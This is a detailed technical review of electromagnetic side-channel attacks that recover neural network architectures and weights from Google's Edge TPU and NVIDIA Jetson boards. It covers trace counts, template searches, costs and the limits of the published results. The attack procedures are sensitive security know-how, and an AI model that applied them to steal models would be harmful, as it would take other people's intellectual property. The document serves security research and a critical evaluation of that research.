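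Many of the differences were visible by eye. Three versions of the DenseNet network produced similar patterns but had different running times. NASNet took about as long as one version of EfficientNet, but its signal often dropped almost to zero. The researchers then automated the comparison with a small neural network. They made eight copies of each architecture with different random weights, using five to train and tune the classifier and the other three to test it. It classified 99 percent of the 900 test traces correctly. Because the test copies had new weights, the classifier must have learned to recognise the architectures rather than particular sets of weights.

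After this training, the attacker needs only one trace from the victim. However, the researchers trained and tested the classifier on the same device, so they did not show that it works on a second Jetson Nano. They also made the attack easier by running the GPU at 76 MHz, about a twelfth of its top speed, and using a start signal.

The slow clock may matter less here than it would in an attack on weights. The researchers averaged the signal over one-microsecond windows (1,000 points, or 76 clock cycles) before comparing traces, so the method relies on slow changes in the signal as the GPU moves from layer to layer. It could plausibly work at full clock speed too, but they did not test this.

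Horváth and colleagues argue that a fixed list is realistic because developers often choose a proven architecture instead of designing their own. A match gives the attacker all the published settings for that architecture. However, a published architecture was never secret, and the match reveals none of the trained weights.

### Why a fixed list fails on an unseen network

A classifier with 15 outputs can identify only 15 architectures. Its scores for them always add up to 1, so a trace from any other network still gets a best match, possibly with a high score. The attacker could treat low scores as "unknown", which would avoid some false matches but would not reveal the architecture. The timing attack on Intel's stick has the same weakness, because some known network's curve is always the best fit. Horváth and colleagues state that their attack does not work on an architecture missing from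 the training data.

The attack may fail to recognize an architecture on its list if the victim runs it differently. The researchers used only 32×32 images. MobileNet takes longer to process larger images, so its trace might then resemble that of another network on the list. The researchers also note that their results depend on the GPU and on the version of TensorRT, NVIDIA's software for running networks efficiently. TensorRT times several ways of computing each layer and keeps the fastest, so a new version may change the trace even if the network stays the same.

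A longer list can cover more published networks, but not every custom one. If each layer has 100 possible combinations of settings, there are 100^10, or 10^20, possible ten-layer networks. Horváth and colleagues recorded 1,000 traces per architecture to train and tune their classifier, which would be impractical for so many networks. An attacker who could identify each layer separately would have to consider only 100 candidates per layer, or 1,000 in total.

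Identifying each layer separately is difficult because a layer's signal also depends on the layers before it. A 3×3 kernel that moves one pixel at a time over a 28×28 image, without padding, is applied at 676 positions (26×26). If an earlier layer has already reduced the image to 13×13, the same kernel is applied at only 121 positions, so the computation is much shorter. Kurian and colleagues argue that a classifier trained in advance would therefore have to cover the possible combinations of earlier layers, which would again make the number of candidates enormous. The NVDLA experiment largely avoided this problem because it tested the classifiers on LeNet's first convolutional and pooling layers.

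How well an attack trained in advance works depends on what is new about the victim's network. Kurian and colleagues say that all such attacks fail on settings missing from their training data. But *Electromagnetic Side-Channel Analysis of Deep-Learning Architectures on Reconfigurable Edge Hardware* (Sharma, 2025) reports that a system trained on traces from a clone device running the AMD-Xilinx DPU generalised to architectures it had not seen. The system identifies a network layer by layer, so the two findings could both be true if the unseen networks were new arrangements of familiar layers. A classifier trained on 3×3 and 5×5 kernels may recognise them in a new order, but it has no label for an 11×11 kernel.

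Horváth and colleagues suggest another approach, running only the first layer on the profiling device, then the first two, then the first three, to see what each one adds to the trace. They tried this on a network of three dense layers with 32 neurons each and could mark where each layer and activation function began and ended. *TPUXtract* also works one layer at a time, and creates its templates during the attack. Once the attacker has identified the earlier layers, they can test each candidate for the next layer with those layers in front of it.

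## Google's Edge TPU: recovering the architecture layer by layer

In December 2024, Ashley Kurian, Anuj Dubey, Ferhat Yaman and Aydin Aysu of North Carolina State University published *TPUXtract*, which they describe as the first attack to steal a network's architecture from Google's Edge TPU. They also reported the weakness to Google. The researchers recovered an average of 99.91 percent of the hyperparameters of 18 networks that Google distributes for the chip. News reports presented this figure as showing that whole models could be copied, but the researchers published no test of a working copy.

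### A chip with few public details

The researchers attacked a Coral Dev Board, a single-board computer that Google sells to developers. Most of the board is ordinary hardware, including memory, storage, Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and an NXP i.MX 8M processor that runs Linux. The Edge TPU is a separate chip that only runs neural networks. Google's *Coral Dev Board datasheet* (2022) lists its speed as 4 trillion operations per second and its efficiency as 2 trillion operations per second per watt, so it draws about 2 watts at full speed.

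To use the chip, a developer trains a network elsewhere, converts it to 8-bit numbers in the TensorFlow Lite format, and runs it through Google's publicly available compiler. Google keeps the chip's instruction set, its circuit design, and the compiler's inner workings secret.

Kurian and colleagues also treated the clock speed as undisclosed and worked it out from the radiation. They measured the spectrum above the chip and ignored everything up to 240 MHz, because the module's datasheet assigns those frequencies to other functions, such as Wi-Fi and HDMI. Above that, a strong peak stood out at 500 MHz. To check the figure, they assumed that the chip contains a 64×64 grid of multiplying units, as earlier researchers had described it. If each unit does one multiplication and one addition per clock cycle, the speed is

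64 × 64 × 2 × 500 million ≈ 4.1 trillion operations per second,

which agrees with the advertised 4 trillion.

Google had already published the clock speed of a related product. Its *Coral M2 Dual EdgeTPU datasheet* (2020) lists 500 MHz as the maximum, and Coral's *Manage the PCIe module temperature* lists the same speed as the default for modules that connect over PCIe, a standard link between a processor and add-on chips. The researchers' inference was therefore right, but the clock speed was less secret than they thought.

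The researchers removed the board's fan and heat sink to get the probe closer, then cooled the chip with an external fan. Temperature can affect the attack by changing the chip's clock speed. On the PCIe modules, the driver halves the clock speed by default when the chip reaches 85 °C. In Google's tests of the sister product, the image classifier MobileNet V2 took 2.4 milliseconds per image at 500 MHz and 3.9 at 250 MHz. A template recorded at one speed would not line up with a victim's trace recorded at the other.

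The Edge TPU is a difficult target for CEMA, which has to pick out the contribution of a single weight while 4,096 units work at once. Recovering the architecture is easier in this respect, because the attacker wants to know how long the chip works on each layer and in what rhythm, and all the units contribute to that pattern.

### Two identical layers with different traces

Kurian and colleagues compared two small networks to show how much a layer's trace depends on the layers before it. Both take a 28×28 image and end in the same pooling layer. They differ only in the initial convolution, which has 8 filters in one network and 32 in the other. A filter is a set of kernels that together produce one output image, or channel.

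With a 2×2 kernel, a stride of 1 and no padding, each filter turns the 28×28 image into a 27×27 one. The pooling layer therefore receives 5,832 values in the first network and 23,328 in the second. Its settings are the same in both networks, but it processes four times as much data in the second, and the two traces look very different.

The effect extends beyond the next layer. The pooling layer passes on four times as many channels, so a third layer would also behave differently in the two networks. A template for the tenth layer is reliable only if the attacker has the right sizes for the nine before it.

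### Counting the possible layers

The researchers listed the settings they considered plausible for networks on the Edge TPU. The list includes depthwise convolutions, which apply a separate kernel to each channel, so the previous layer determines their number of filters. ReLU6 is ReLU with its output capped at 6.

| Layer type | Settings | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 9 filter counts (8, 16, 32 and so on up to 2,048) × 6 kernel sizes (2 to 7) × 2 activation functions (ReLU, ReLU6) × 2 strides × 2 kinds of padding | 432 |
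| Depthwise convolution | 6 kernel sizes × 2 activation functions × 2 strides × 2 kinds of padding | 48 |
| Pooling | 6 window sizes × 2 types (maximum, average) × 2 strides × 2 kinds of padding | 48 |
| Dense | 1,000 node counts × 5 activation functions | 5,000 |
| Total | | 5,528 |

Identifying two layers jointly would require 5,528², or about 30.6 million, templates, while identifying them one after the other requires 2 × 5,528, or 11,056. In general, k layers require 5,528^k templates jointly and 5,528 × k one at a time. For a 28-layer network, the joint approach would require about 6 × 10^104 templates, too many to record, while the sequential approach requires 154,784.

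### The first two layers of MobileNet V1

The researchers illustrate the method with MobileNet V1, a family of compact image classifiers designed for phones and other small devices (Howard, Zhu and colleagues, 2017, *MobileNets*).

The attacker first runs the victim's network on a random input and records a trace. The trace begins with a quieter stretch while the device converts the input to 8-bit numbers. The attacker's program discards everything before the signal first exceeds a fixed share of its maximum. Kurian and colleagues point out that dummy operations during this stretch could cause the program to misidentify where the first layer begins. *No TPU Left Behind* (2025) describes a later defence for the same chip.

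Next, the attacker builds a small network for each of the 5,528 possible first layers, runs each one on the board and records a single trace as its template. The program slides every template along the victim's trace, one point at a time, and calculates Pearson's correlation at each position:

P(x, y) = r(T_x, V_y)

T_x is the template for configuration x, and V_y is a stretch of the victim's trace of the same length starting at point y. The largest value of P gives the layer's configuration and starting point.

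CEMA uses the same coefficient but compares one moment across thousands of traces. Here the comparison runs along a single trace, in which a typical layer covers 6,000 to 10,000 points. If those points were independent, chance would produce correlations of only about 0.01. Neighbouring points aren't independent, so chance matches will be stronger, but the number of points helps to explain why one trace per template is enough. The attacker doesn't know the victim's weights, so the templates can't contain them. Their absence evidently does little harm, presumably because a layer's pattern depends mostly on how much work the chip does and in what order.

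For MobileNet V1, the best match for the first layer was a convolution with 8 filters, a 3×3 kernel, a stride of 2, ReLU6 and "same" padding, which adds a border around the image. The standard design by Howard and colleagues has 32 filters in that layer, but they also define thinner versions that multiply every filter count by 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25. Coral's *All models*, Google's list of ready-made networks for the chip, includes a version at 0.25. A quarter of 32 is 8, so this is almost certainly the version the researchers attacked. It classifies 40.8 percent of test images correctly, the lowest accuracy of any MobileNet V1 on the list.

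As the template slides along the trace, the correlation rises and falls because a convolution repeats the same work on each batch of pixels. A template that is off by one repetition still fits fairly well, so the program has to look for the highest peak.

The attacker then builds another 5,528 networks, each containing the recovered first layer followed by one candidate for the second. The best match was a depthwise convolution with a 3×3 kernel, a stride of 1, ReLU6 and "same" padding. This layer began about 58 nanoseconds, or 29 clock cycles at 500 MHz, after the first layer ended.

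After recovering each layer, the program checks how much of the trace is left. If enough remains for another layer, it tests the next set of candidates, placing each one after all the layers already recovered.

An attacker can reuse only the templates for the first layer, and only for victims with the same input size. In NC State's press release, *Researchers Demonstrate New Technique for Stealing AI Models*, Kurian says the group already had 5,000 of these first-layer templates. From the second layer on, they need templates that suit the layers recovered so far.

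### Results on 18 networks

The test covered eight image classifiers, three object detectors, four networks that label the regions of an image and three that locate a person's joints. The smallest had 28 layers and the largest 242. To score the attack, the researchers wrote each network as a sequence of settings and calculated

error rate = L(s′, s) / |s|

where s is the true sequence, |s| is its length, s′ is the recovered sequence, and L is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one into the other. They recovered 14 of the 18 networks without an error. The average accuracy was 99.91 percent.

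| Network | Task | Layers | Accuracy | Time at 3 hours per layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet V1 | Classification | 28 | 100% | 3.5 days |
| MobileNet V2 | Classification | 63 | 99.67% | 7.9 days |
| EfficientNet-EdgeTpu (S) | Classification | 63 | 99.68% | 7.9 days |
| ResNet-50 | Classification | 75 | 99.4% | 9.4 days |
| U-Net MobileNet V2 | Labelling regions | 79 | 99.7% | 9.9 days |
| MoveNet Lightning | Locating joints | 155 | 100% | 19.4 days |
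| EfficientDet-Lite0 | Object detection | 242 | 100% | 30.3 days |

The attack got one of MobileNet V2's 308 hyperparameters wrong, an error rate of about 0.32 percent. It identified a dense layer with 965 nodes as one with 963. By the same arithmetic, the error rates for the other imperfect results suggest one mistake each for EfficientNet and U-Net and two for ResNet-50, which would make about five mistakes across all 18 networks.

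The attack may be less reliable on dense layers. Three of the four networks that contain one had errors, compared with one of the other 14. The researchers describe only the MobileNet V2 error in detail, so the other errors may have a different cause. But it is plausible that dense layers are harder to recover, because the attack has to choose among 1,000 neighbouring node counts, whereas each filter count on its list is at least twice the one before. If the chip computes 64 outputs at a time, both 963 and 965 nodes take 15 full batches and one small one, so their templates would be almost identical.

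The researchers say that a mistake in one layer did not affect later ones, and suggest trying alternative guesses when the correlation is unusually low. The MobileNet V2 error is weak evidence for this, because the dense layer is probably the last in the network, with no later layers to affect. Of the MobileNet V2 classifiers that Coral lists, only the one for "900+ birds" could plausibly have 965 outputs, since the others distinguish at least 1,000 categories. If the attack confused 16 filters with 32 near the start, the templates for the following layers would have the wrong input size, and the rest of the search could go wrong.

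The score also measures agreement with the network the chip runs, which can differ from the one its developer designed. For example, the Edge TPU does not support the hard-swish activation function, and the researchers think, based on the true settings, that the compiled networks use ReLU6 instead. In such a case, an attack with a perfect score recovers ReLU6 rather than hard-swish.

### How long the attack takes

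Each layer takes about 3 hours: 2.75 hours to record templates and 0.25 hours to compare them with the trace. A 28-layer network therefore takes 84 hours and a 242-layer network about 30 days. Kurian gave a shorter time for a complete network, "within a day", in Nate Nelson's article for the security publication Dark Reading, *With ‘TPUXtract,’ Attackers Can Steal Orgs’ AI Models*. At 3 hours per layer, a day is enough for eight layers.

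Searching in a better order could make this much faster. Dense layers make up 5,000 of the 5,528 candidates, although most of the tested networks had none. An attacker who tried dense layers last would usually need only 528 templates per layer, which would take about 16 minutes if every template takes equally long to record. Kurian and colleagues suggest starting with likely candidates. For example, a pooling layer never comes first, two in a row are uncommon, and many networks repeat the same short sequence of layers. The researchers have not tested how much time such rules would save.

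An attacker could also split the work across several boards, because the templates for one layer don't depend on each other, but traces from different boards would have to match closely.

### What the headline figure leaves out

The 99.91 percent figure refers to hyperparameters. Kurian and colleagues state that the attack does not recover weights or biases. It also does not recover the images a user feeds into the network, which *Leaking at the Edge*, by Pankner, Gnad and colleagues, targets in a separate attack on the same chip. Kurian and colleagues did not report training a copy with the recovered architecture, so there is no figure for how well one would work.

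The university's press release correctly says that the researchers stole the hyperparameters. It also says that they recreated a stolen model with 99.91 percent accuracy, and quotes Aysu as saying that they went on to recreate the functional model or a close surrogate. A reader could easily conclude that the copy gives the same answers as the original 99.91 percent of the time. SciTechDaily's *AI’s Achilles’ Heel* (2024) reprinted the release under a summary saying that researchers had used the signals to "steal and replicate AI models" with that accuracy.

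Nelson correctly describes hyperparameters as the settings that define a network's structure, but he also writes that an attacker can "recreate a model in its entirety". Later in the article, he explains that this would, in theory, mean combining the attack with methods for stealing weights. The experiments don't support Kurian's suggestion, which Nelson quotes, that a competitor could use the technique to copy ChatGPT. ChatGPT runs in data centres, where a customer cannot hold a probe over the chip, and the search covers only layers for the kind of small image network that runs on an Edge TPU.

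Google publishes all the tested image networks with their weights, and Coral describes them as demonstration models that are not of production quality. This doesn't invalidate the test, because the method does not depend on having seen a network before. But the tests did not include a private network with an unusual design, where an attacker would gain the most from the method.

### Connections the attack could not trace

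In a simple network, each layer passes its output only to the next. Many modern networks also have shortcuts. An add layer sums the outputs of two earlier layers number by number, and a concatenate layer joins two outputs into one larger block. All 18 tested networks except MobileNet V1 contain at least one of these layers.

Add and concatenate layers leave recognisable patterns in the trace, so an attacker can locate them. One of the two inputs comes from the layer immediately before, but the other could come from any earlier layer, and the trace does not show which. When Kurian and colleagues changed the second input of an add layer from layer 1 to layer 3 in a small network, the trace looked the same.

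An attacker can sometimes find which earlier layers feed an add layer. If the weights and biases of both input layers are set to zero, the add layer sums only zeros and its signal weakens. When one input is already known, the attacker can zero it together with one candidate at a time until the signal weakens, which identifies the other input. This worked in an example with three candidate layers. It failed for concatenate layers, which only move data, so their signal is the same whether or not the data are zeros. Thirteen of the 18 tested networks contain concatenate layers.

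Switching off layers in someone else's network is also difficult. The researchers suggest controlling the network's inputs or injecting faults (disturbing the chip so that it makes errors), but they tried neither on the Edge TPU. For the main test, they assumed that the attacker guesses all connections correctly, so the 99.91 percent figure does not account for wrong guesses.

In the paper's examples, a wrong guess about a shortcut's source did not stop the attack from identifying the next layer, probably because the alternative sources supplied data of the same size. The recovered architecture would still be wrong. A network with ten shortcuts and three possible sources for each could be connected in 3^10, or 59,049, ways. An expert would do much better than chance with a network like ResNet-50, which repeats the same shortcut pattern throughout, but a custom design may offer fewer clues.

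### Layers missing from the published search space

The list of 5,528 settings omits many of the layers that the attack reportedly recovered. Its kernel sizes run from 2 to 7, but MobileNet V1 relies on 1×1 kernels, which combine the channels at each pixel without using neighbouring pixels. In the design by Howard and colleagues, 13 of the 28 layers use 1×1 kernels, and in the full-size version those layers account for about 95 percent of the multiplications and additions. The third layer is one of them, so a search limited to the published list would fail immediately after the two layers in the researchers' example. Yet they report 100 percent accuracy for the whole network.

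MobileNet V2 departs from the published list in more ways. According to *MobileNetV2* (Sandler, Howard and colleagues, 2018), every ordinary convolution after the first has a 1×1 kernel. The last convolution in each of the network's blocks has no activation function, while the list allows only ReLU and ReLU6. Some layers have 24, 96, 160, 320 or 1,280 filters, none of which is a power of two.

The thinner versions of MobileNet V1 cause the same problem. Coral lists MobileNet V1 BodyPix, which labels parts of the body, only at a width of 0.75. At that width, the first layer has 24 filters instead of 32, and later layers have 48 or 96. The researchers report 100 percent accuracy for this network too. Seven of the 18 tested networks use MobileNet V1 or V2 as their base.

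Most likely, the researchers searched more settings than they published. They describe the published list as a selection of common settings that an attacker can extend, but they don't say which settings they added. If they added only settings that occur in the tested networks, the attack was easier than it would be against an unknown network, whose filter counts the attacker can't know in advance.

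A search for an unknown network would need a longer list of candidates. If the attacker allowed every multiple of 8 from 8 to 2,048 as a filter count, added 1×1 kernels and included convolutions without an activation function, there would be 256 × 7 × 3 × 2 × 2, or 21,504, possible convolutions instead of 432. With the other layer types unchanged, the total would be 26,600 candidates per layer. At the researchers' speed, each layer would take about 14 hours and a 28-layer network about 17 days. The attack would still be feasible, especially if the attacker tried likely settings first.

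Accuracy might suffer more than speed. Powers of two are easy to tell apart because each doubles the number of filters. With a list in steps of 8, the attack would have to distinguish 320 filters from 328, which is closer to counting nodes in a dense layer. The published results do not show how often it would succeed.

### Access to the board

The attacker needs to know that the device uses TensorFlow Lite, remove the cooling parts and place a probe over the chip. They don't need administrator rights, and they don't need to see the network's outputs or choose special inputs, as long as the inputs have the right dimensions. Nelson puts the cost of the researchers' equipment at many thousands of dollars.

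The researchers also controlled the board's software. They installed Google's version of Linux, opened a command shell and set one of the board's pins to signal the start of each run. The pin gave only a rough starting time, so they used additional equipment that detected a distinctive pattern in the radiation and aligned the recordings to it. Such equipment might find the start without the pin, but the researchers did not report trying this.

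A finished product may offer none of this control. The datasheet for the Google board lists High Assurance Boot, a processor feature that manufacturers can use to stop a device from starting unapproved software. A camera maker can use it to keep buyers from installing their own system or loading their own networks. On a board without such protection, an attacker with a shell and permission to read the model file can copy it, including the weights, without using a side channel.

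The attack is therefore most useful against a device whose model file is out of reach but which still accepts other networks, or against a locked device if the attacker owns a second board for making the templates. The press release describes the second case. *TPUXtract* assumes an attacker with more access, who can replace the victim's network with their own on the same setup. Templates from a second board would have to match despite small differences between the chips and in the position of the probe, and the researchers report no test of this.

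## NVIDIA's Jetson Nano and Orin Nano: recovering weights from the general-purpose cores

Horvath and colleagues circulated a first version of *BarraCUDA* in 2023 and published the final one at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025. As far as they knew, nobody had previously recovered a neural network's weights from a GPU through a physical side channel. The 2023 version covers the Jetson Nano, and the final one adds the newer Jetson Orin Nano. On both boards, they attacked the GPU's general-purpose cores, which NVIDIA calls CUDA cores. The Orin Nano also has Tensor Cores, units for multiplying matrices, but the networks in these experiments did not use them.

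*BarraCUDA* assumes the usual threat model for attacks on weights. The attacker could get the architecture from one of the earlier attacks on the Jetson Nano. They must know the inputs but, at least for 16-bit weights, do not have to choose them.

### How a GPU shares out a layer

A GPU program consists of functions that run as many parallel threads, each executing the same instructions on different data. In a convolutional layer, different threads compute different parts of the output, and each keeps its running totals in registers, which are small storage locations inside the processor.

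The threads run on a streaming multiprocessor, a block of cores with its own memory and schedulers. The Jetson Nano has one, with 128 cores divided among four processing units. The multiprocessor splits the threads into groups of 32, called warps, and assigns each warp to a processing unit. The threads in a warp normally execute the same instruction at the same time. A scheduler picks from the warps that are ready, so a given multiplication may happen a few clock cycles earlier in one run than in the next.

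This scheduling adds to the timing jitter. The Jetson Nano's 128 cores also work in parallel, and each can update two 16-bit totals at once, for up to 256 updates per cycle. By Brier and colleagues' formula, an attacker who predicts one of 256 equal contributions gets a correlation of at most √(1/256), or about 0.06. The chip's four CPU cores, which run Linux, add noise that lowers the correlation further.

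*BarraCUDA* models a single thread and treats the rest as noise. In slides from May 2024, Horvath and colleagues already listed better options, such as predicting all the threads that use the same weight at the same time. That requires knowing exactly which inputs each thread loads, whereas the single-thread model needs only a fraction of the inputs.

### Reading the compiled code

Developers usually prepare a network for a Jetson with TensorRT, whose source code NVIDIA does not publish. But TensorRT produces a program that the GPU can run, and Horvath and colleagues disassembled it, translating the machine code into a readable list of instructions.

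For 16-bit weights, the code for a convolutional layer has three parts. The first prepares 64 accumulator registers. The second multiplies inputs by weights and adds the products to those registers. The third adds the biases and applies ReLU in four rounds, each on a different set of registers. The threads wait for each other between parts, and the signal drops almost to zero when they do, so the researchers could find all three parts by eye in a trace.

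The middle part matters most for stealing weights. Each register holds two 16-bit numbers side by side, and a single instruction carries out two separate updates:

a ← a + w_a x_a

b ← b + w_b x_b

The inputs x_a and x_b come from two input channels, such as the red and green values of a pixel. The two totals stay separate until the last part of the code adds them. Each total therefore grows by one product at a time, and each new value depends on only one weight the attacker does not yet know.

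If every step leaks, the attacker can guess the weights one at a time, with at most 65,536 (2^16) guesses for each. Horvath and colleagues assumed, as in *CSI NN*, that weights lie between −5 and 5, which cuts the maximum to 35,330, the number of 16-bit floating-point values in that range.

### Finding the moment at which a weight leaks

The code shows the order of the sums but not when each one appears in the trace. To find out, the researchers ran TVLA separately for each weight in a kernel, keeping the inputs constant and the other weights at zero.

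With 45,000 traces, the test on the kernel's first weight gave several t-values just over the threshold of 4.5. The bias showed up much more clearly, with t-values several times as high from 37,000 traces. Each test used less than 1 percent of the 5 million traces needed to recover the first weight.

Some of these peaks don't help an attacker. The GPU also leaks when it loads a weight from memory, before any multiplication, and TVLA detects this leakage because the weight differs between the two sets. But CEMA needs a value that depends on both the weight and a known, changing input. Horvath and colleagues therefore checked each candidate moment by correlating the traces with the true partial sums, which they could calculate because they had set the weights. They still found ghost peaks, which correlate with the true values but do not help CEMA choose between guesses.

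The GPU's unstable clock complicated the search. One alignment method stretches and squeezes each trace until all the recognisable patterns line up. This let the researchers examine the whole computation at once but weakened the leakage, so they used it only to find the right moments. For the attack itself, they returned to the raw traces and aligned them on a single pattern near the targeted sum. The rest of each trace stays misaligned, but this doesn't affect the attack on that sum. The attacker then repeats the alignment elsewhere for other weights.

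### Recovering 16-bit weights on the Jetson Nano

The attacker now applies CEMA to the partial sums, recovering the weights one at a time from 35,330 candidates each. After recovering all of a kernel's weights, the attacker guesses the bias in the same way, by predicting either the sum after the bias is added or the output of ReLU. Once a layer is recovered, the attacker can calculate the inputs to the next. The attacker can use the same traces throughout, because random inputs exercise every weight in the network.

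Horvath and colleagues began with a tiny network of two convolutional layers, each with a single kernel of five weights. The network's first weight was −1.22. After 3.2 million traces, the leading candidate was −1.212, an error of less than 1 percent, while the true value ranked 106th. The true value ranked first only after more than 5 million traces. Two weights in the second layer needed just 800,000 and 1.2 million traces.

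The correlations plotted in the slides are on the order of 0.01. At that level, the 28/ρ² rule would predict 280,000 traces, far fewer than it took to recover the first weight. As in *CSI NN*, this is probably because some wrong guesses fit almost as well as the right one. Near 1.22, neighbouring 16-bit numbers differ by only about 0.001, so their predicted leakage is almost identical. An attacker who accepted an approximate weight could stop much sooner, but the error would carry into later partial sums.

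A more realistic target was EfficientNet-B0, a published image classifier designed to be small. The attack recovered 9,564 parameters from two of its layers, using up to 20 million traces. Collecting the traces took 10 days, at about 23 per second, and aligning them took another day or two.

Attacking the larger network did not take more traces than attacking the tiny one, which is surprising because the larger network computes many kernels in parallel and each should add noise. The researchers even recovered its bias sooner, within 5 million traces, and could not explain why, beyond noting that the code differs slightly.

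Predictions based on Hamming weight recovered weights from both networks. Predictions based on Hamming distance recovered weights from EfficientNet but not from the tiny network, although they correlated with its traces. Hamming weight usually leaks when a value travels over a bus, and Hamming distance when a register is overwritten. The success of both leakage models suggests that more than one component of the GPU leaks the weights, so protecting the registers alone might not be enough.

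### Eight-bit weights on the Orin Nano

Reducing the weights to 8 bits ought to make the search trivial, with 256 candidates instead of 35,330. But TensorRT uses a different instruction for 8-bit networks on the general-purpose cores. It multiplies four inputs by four weights and adds all four products to a 32-bit total in one step:

s_new = s_old + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3 + w_4x_4

The register never holds the total with only one of the products added, so an attacker who watches it must guess four 8-bit weights together. That gives 2^32, or about 4.3 billion, combinations.

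The four inputs belong to different channels, so an attacker who can set three channels to zero eliminates three of the products, whatever their weights are, and needs at most 256 guesses for the remaining weight. They can then repeat the attack with a different channel switched on. The first layer is often easier to attack because images usually have fewer than four channels. The code uses only one of the four places for a greyscale image and three for a colour image.

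A rough estimate of how much this matters assumes that the analysis takes six minutes for 35,330 candidates, the researchers' rate for 16-bit weights, and that the time is proportional to the number of candidates.

| Sum that leaks | Weights guessed together | Candidates | Analysis time on one GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 1 | 35,330 | 6 minutes |
| 8-bit weights, one active channel | 1 | 256 | 3 seconds |
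| 8-bit weights, three active channels | 3 | 16.8 million | 2 days |
| 8-bit weights, four active channels | 4 | 4.3 billion | 1.4 years |

Setting the other channels to zero reduces the attacker's computation but requires more recordings, because traces made with one channel switched on can't be used to recover the weights of the others. Horvath and colleagues found the same trade-off on the Jetson Nano when they set all inputs but one to zero. Recovering a single weight took fewer traces, but every weight needed its own set, which they consider infeasible for a large model. Choosing inputs is also harder for later layers, because the attacker must find an image that makes the earlier layers output zeros in the right places. For the first layer, they can supply a suitable image directly.

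On the Orin Nano, the researchers recovered 316 weights from one layer. They needed about 300,000 traces per weight on average and at most 3 million, far fewer than on the older board. Integer sums may have helped by avoiding the rounding problem of 16-bit floating-point numbers. The slower clock may have helped too, at 625 MHz compared with 921 MHz on the Jetson Nano. *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues' paper on a later attack on the Orin Nano's Tensor Cores, states that *BarraCUDA* required millions of traces. That matches the results for the Jetson Nano and the hardest weights on the Orin Nano, but not the Orin Nano's average.

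### Batches and dense layers

In the main experiments, the device processes one input at a time. Servers often process inputs in batches, and an edge device might do the same with images from several cameras. Each weight then multiplies several inputs, possibly at the same moment. Horvath and colleagues argue that this should not stop the attack, because the attacker can predict the combined leakage of all the sums that share the weight.

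Computing several sums in parallel might even help the attacker. When correlations are as low as 0.01, nearly all the variation in the signal comes from other activity, so a few more sums hardly increase the noise. If eight sums that use the same weight change at the same time and the attacker predicts all eight, the useful signal grows by a factor of √8. The correlation rises from 0.01 to about 0.028, so the attack needs about an eighth as many traces. This works only if the eight sums fall within the probe's range and the attacker knows how the GPU schedules them. *Kraken* later exploited a similar effect among the threads of a single warp.

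Another program running on the GPU at the same time would add noise to the attacker's measurements. This is unlikely to be a problem on the Jetson Nano for larger layers, which run with 128 threads and so occupy all 128 cores. A bigger GPU has more streaming multiprocessors and can run different programs at once. An attacker would then have to find the multiprocessors that run the network and might need several probes to cover them.

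The researchers also examined dense layers, whose code has the same design as the code for convolutions, with an accumulator for each node's weighted sum. The 8-bit version uses the same four-product instruction, so an attacker again has to guess 32 bits at a time unless some of the inputs are zero.

Dense layers usually come late in an image classifier, where an attacker can't set the inputs directly. ReLU may supply the zeros instead, since it turns every negative value into zero. An attacker who has recovered all the earlier layers can calculate which traces have zeros in three of the four places. If each value is zero half the time, independently of the others, one trace in eight is usable for a given weight. The attack would then need about eight times as many traces but only 256 guesses per weight, in principle without control over the inputs.

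Dense layers also give the attacker fewer chances to observe each weight, because they use it only once per image. A convolution reuses each weight at every position in the image, so a single run offers many chances to observe it.

### What a whole model would cost

EfficientNet-B0 has about 5.3 million parameters, so the 9,564 recovered on the Jetson Nano are 0.18 percent of the network. At six minutes each, even these represent 40 days of work for one GPU. The whole network would take

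5.3 million × 6 minutes = 31.8 million minutes,

or about 60 years. Spread perfectly over 1,000 machines, the same work would take 22 days. This is a calculation and not a result, and it assumes that deeper layers are no harder to attack than the first two.

Reaching six minutes took considerable optimisation. For each weight, the program correlates 35,330 candidates with 32 points in the trace, giving 1.13 million correlation coefficients, each computed over millions of traces. Existing open-source software needed about an hour of processor time per weight. Horvath and colleagues wrote a GPU version that reads the data once, keeps running statistics and combines the results from separate portions. On large sets of traces, it typically ran ten times as fast as a multithreaded CPU program.

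In their slides, they estimate that recovering the weights of a 5-million-weight network would cost $50,000 to $60,000, at five minutes per weight on a consumer graphics card. That is about 417,000 hours of GPU time, so the estimate implies a price of only 12 to 14 cents an hour. At 50 cents an hour, the total would be about $208,000.

The same slides give 70,000 GPU-hours as the training time for the 48 networks in Tesla's Autopilot. The figures are for different hardware, but they suggest that stealing a small network this way can take more computing than training one. A thief would mainly avoid the work of collecting and labelling data, and the need for expertise in designing the training.

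The attacker cannot recover all 5.3 million weights in parallel, because each layer's inputs depend on the layers before it, and each partial sum depends on the weights already added. But different kernels in a layer are independent, and several machines can split the candidates or traces for a single weight. A thousand machines could therefore stay fairly busy, with some loss of efficiency.

The assumption about depth is much weaker. In the noise-free simulations by Qaiss and colleagues, the number of traces needed roughly doubled with each layer. If that held throughout an 18-layer network, the last layer would need 2^17, or about 131,000, times as many traces as the first. If the first layer took 10 days of collection, the last layer alone would take about 3,600 years. In *BarraCUDA*'s tiny network, by contrast, recovering the reported weights took fewer traces for the second layer than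 for the first, but two layers are too few to show a trend that only becomes serious in deeper layers.

In the 2023 version, Horvath and colleagues concluded that attacks on moderate-size models are well within reach of well-funded adversaries. In *Kraken*, however, they call extracting every layer a challenging problem, largely because of the computing power it requires. The experiments support this more cautious statement. A well-funded attacker could buy more GPUs, but nobody has yet measured how many traces it would take to extract the tenth or fifteenth layer of a network on a Jetson.

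### How the test differs from a theft

The experiments used random weights rather than trained ones. CEMA works the same way on both, but the random weights that the paper gives as examples, such as −1.22, 0.82 and −0.77, are fairly large. Trained networks contain many weights close to zero, whose products barely change a 16-bit running total. Training also changes the data that reach the deeper layers, which affects how easily an attacker can distinguish the candidate weights there. A random network also has no useful accuracy to copy, so the experiments cannot show how well a stolen classifier would perform.

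The researchers modified the published EfficientNet architecture. Its convolutional layers have no biases, so they added some to the first layer to show that they could recover them. They may also have made a larger change, since the first two convolutions in the standard design contain only 864 and 288 weights. If those are the two layers behind the 9,564 parameters, as in the 2023 version, the second was probably an ordinary convolution across all channels instead of EfficientNet's depthwise one. This would make the demonstration larger, but less representative of a network that a company might have deployed.

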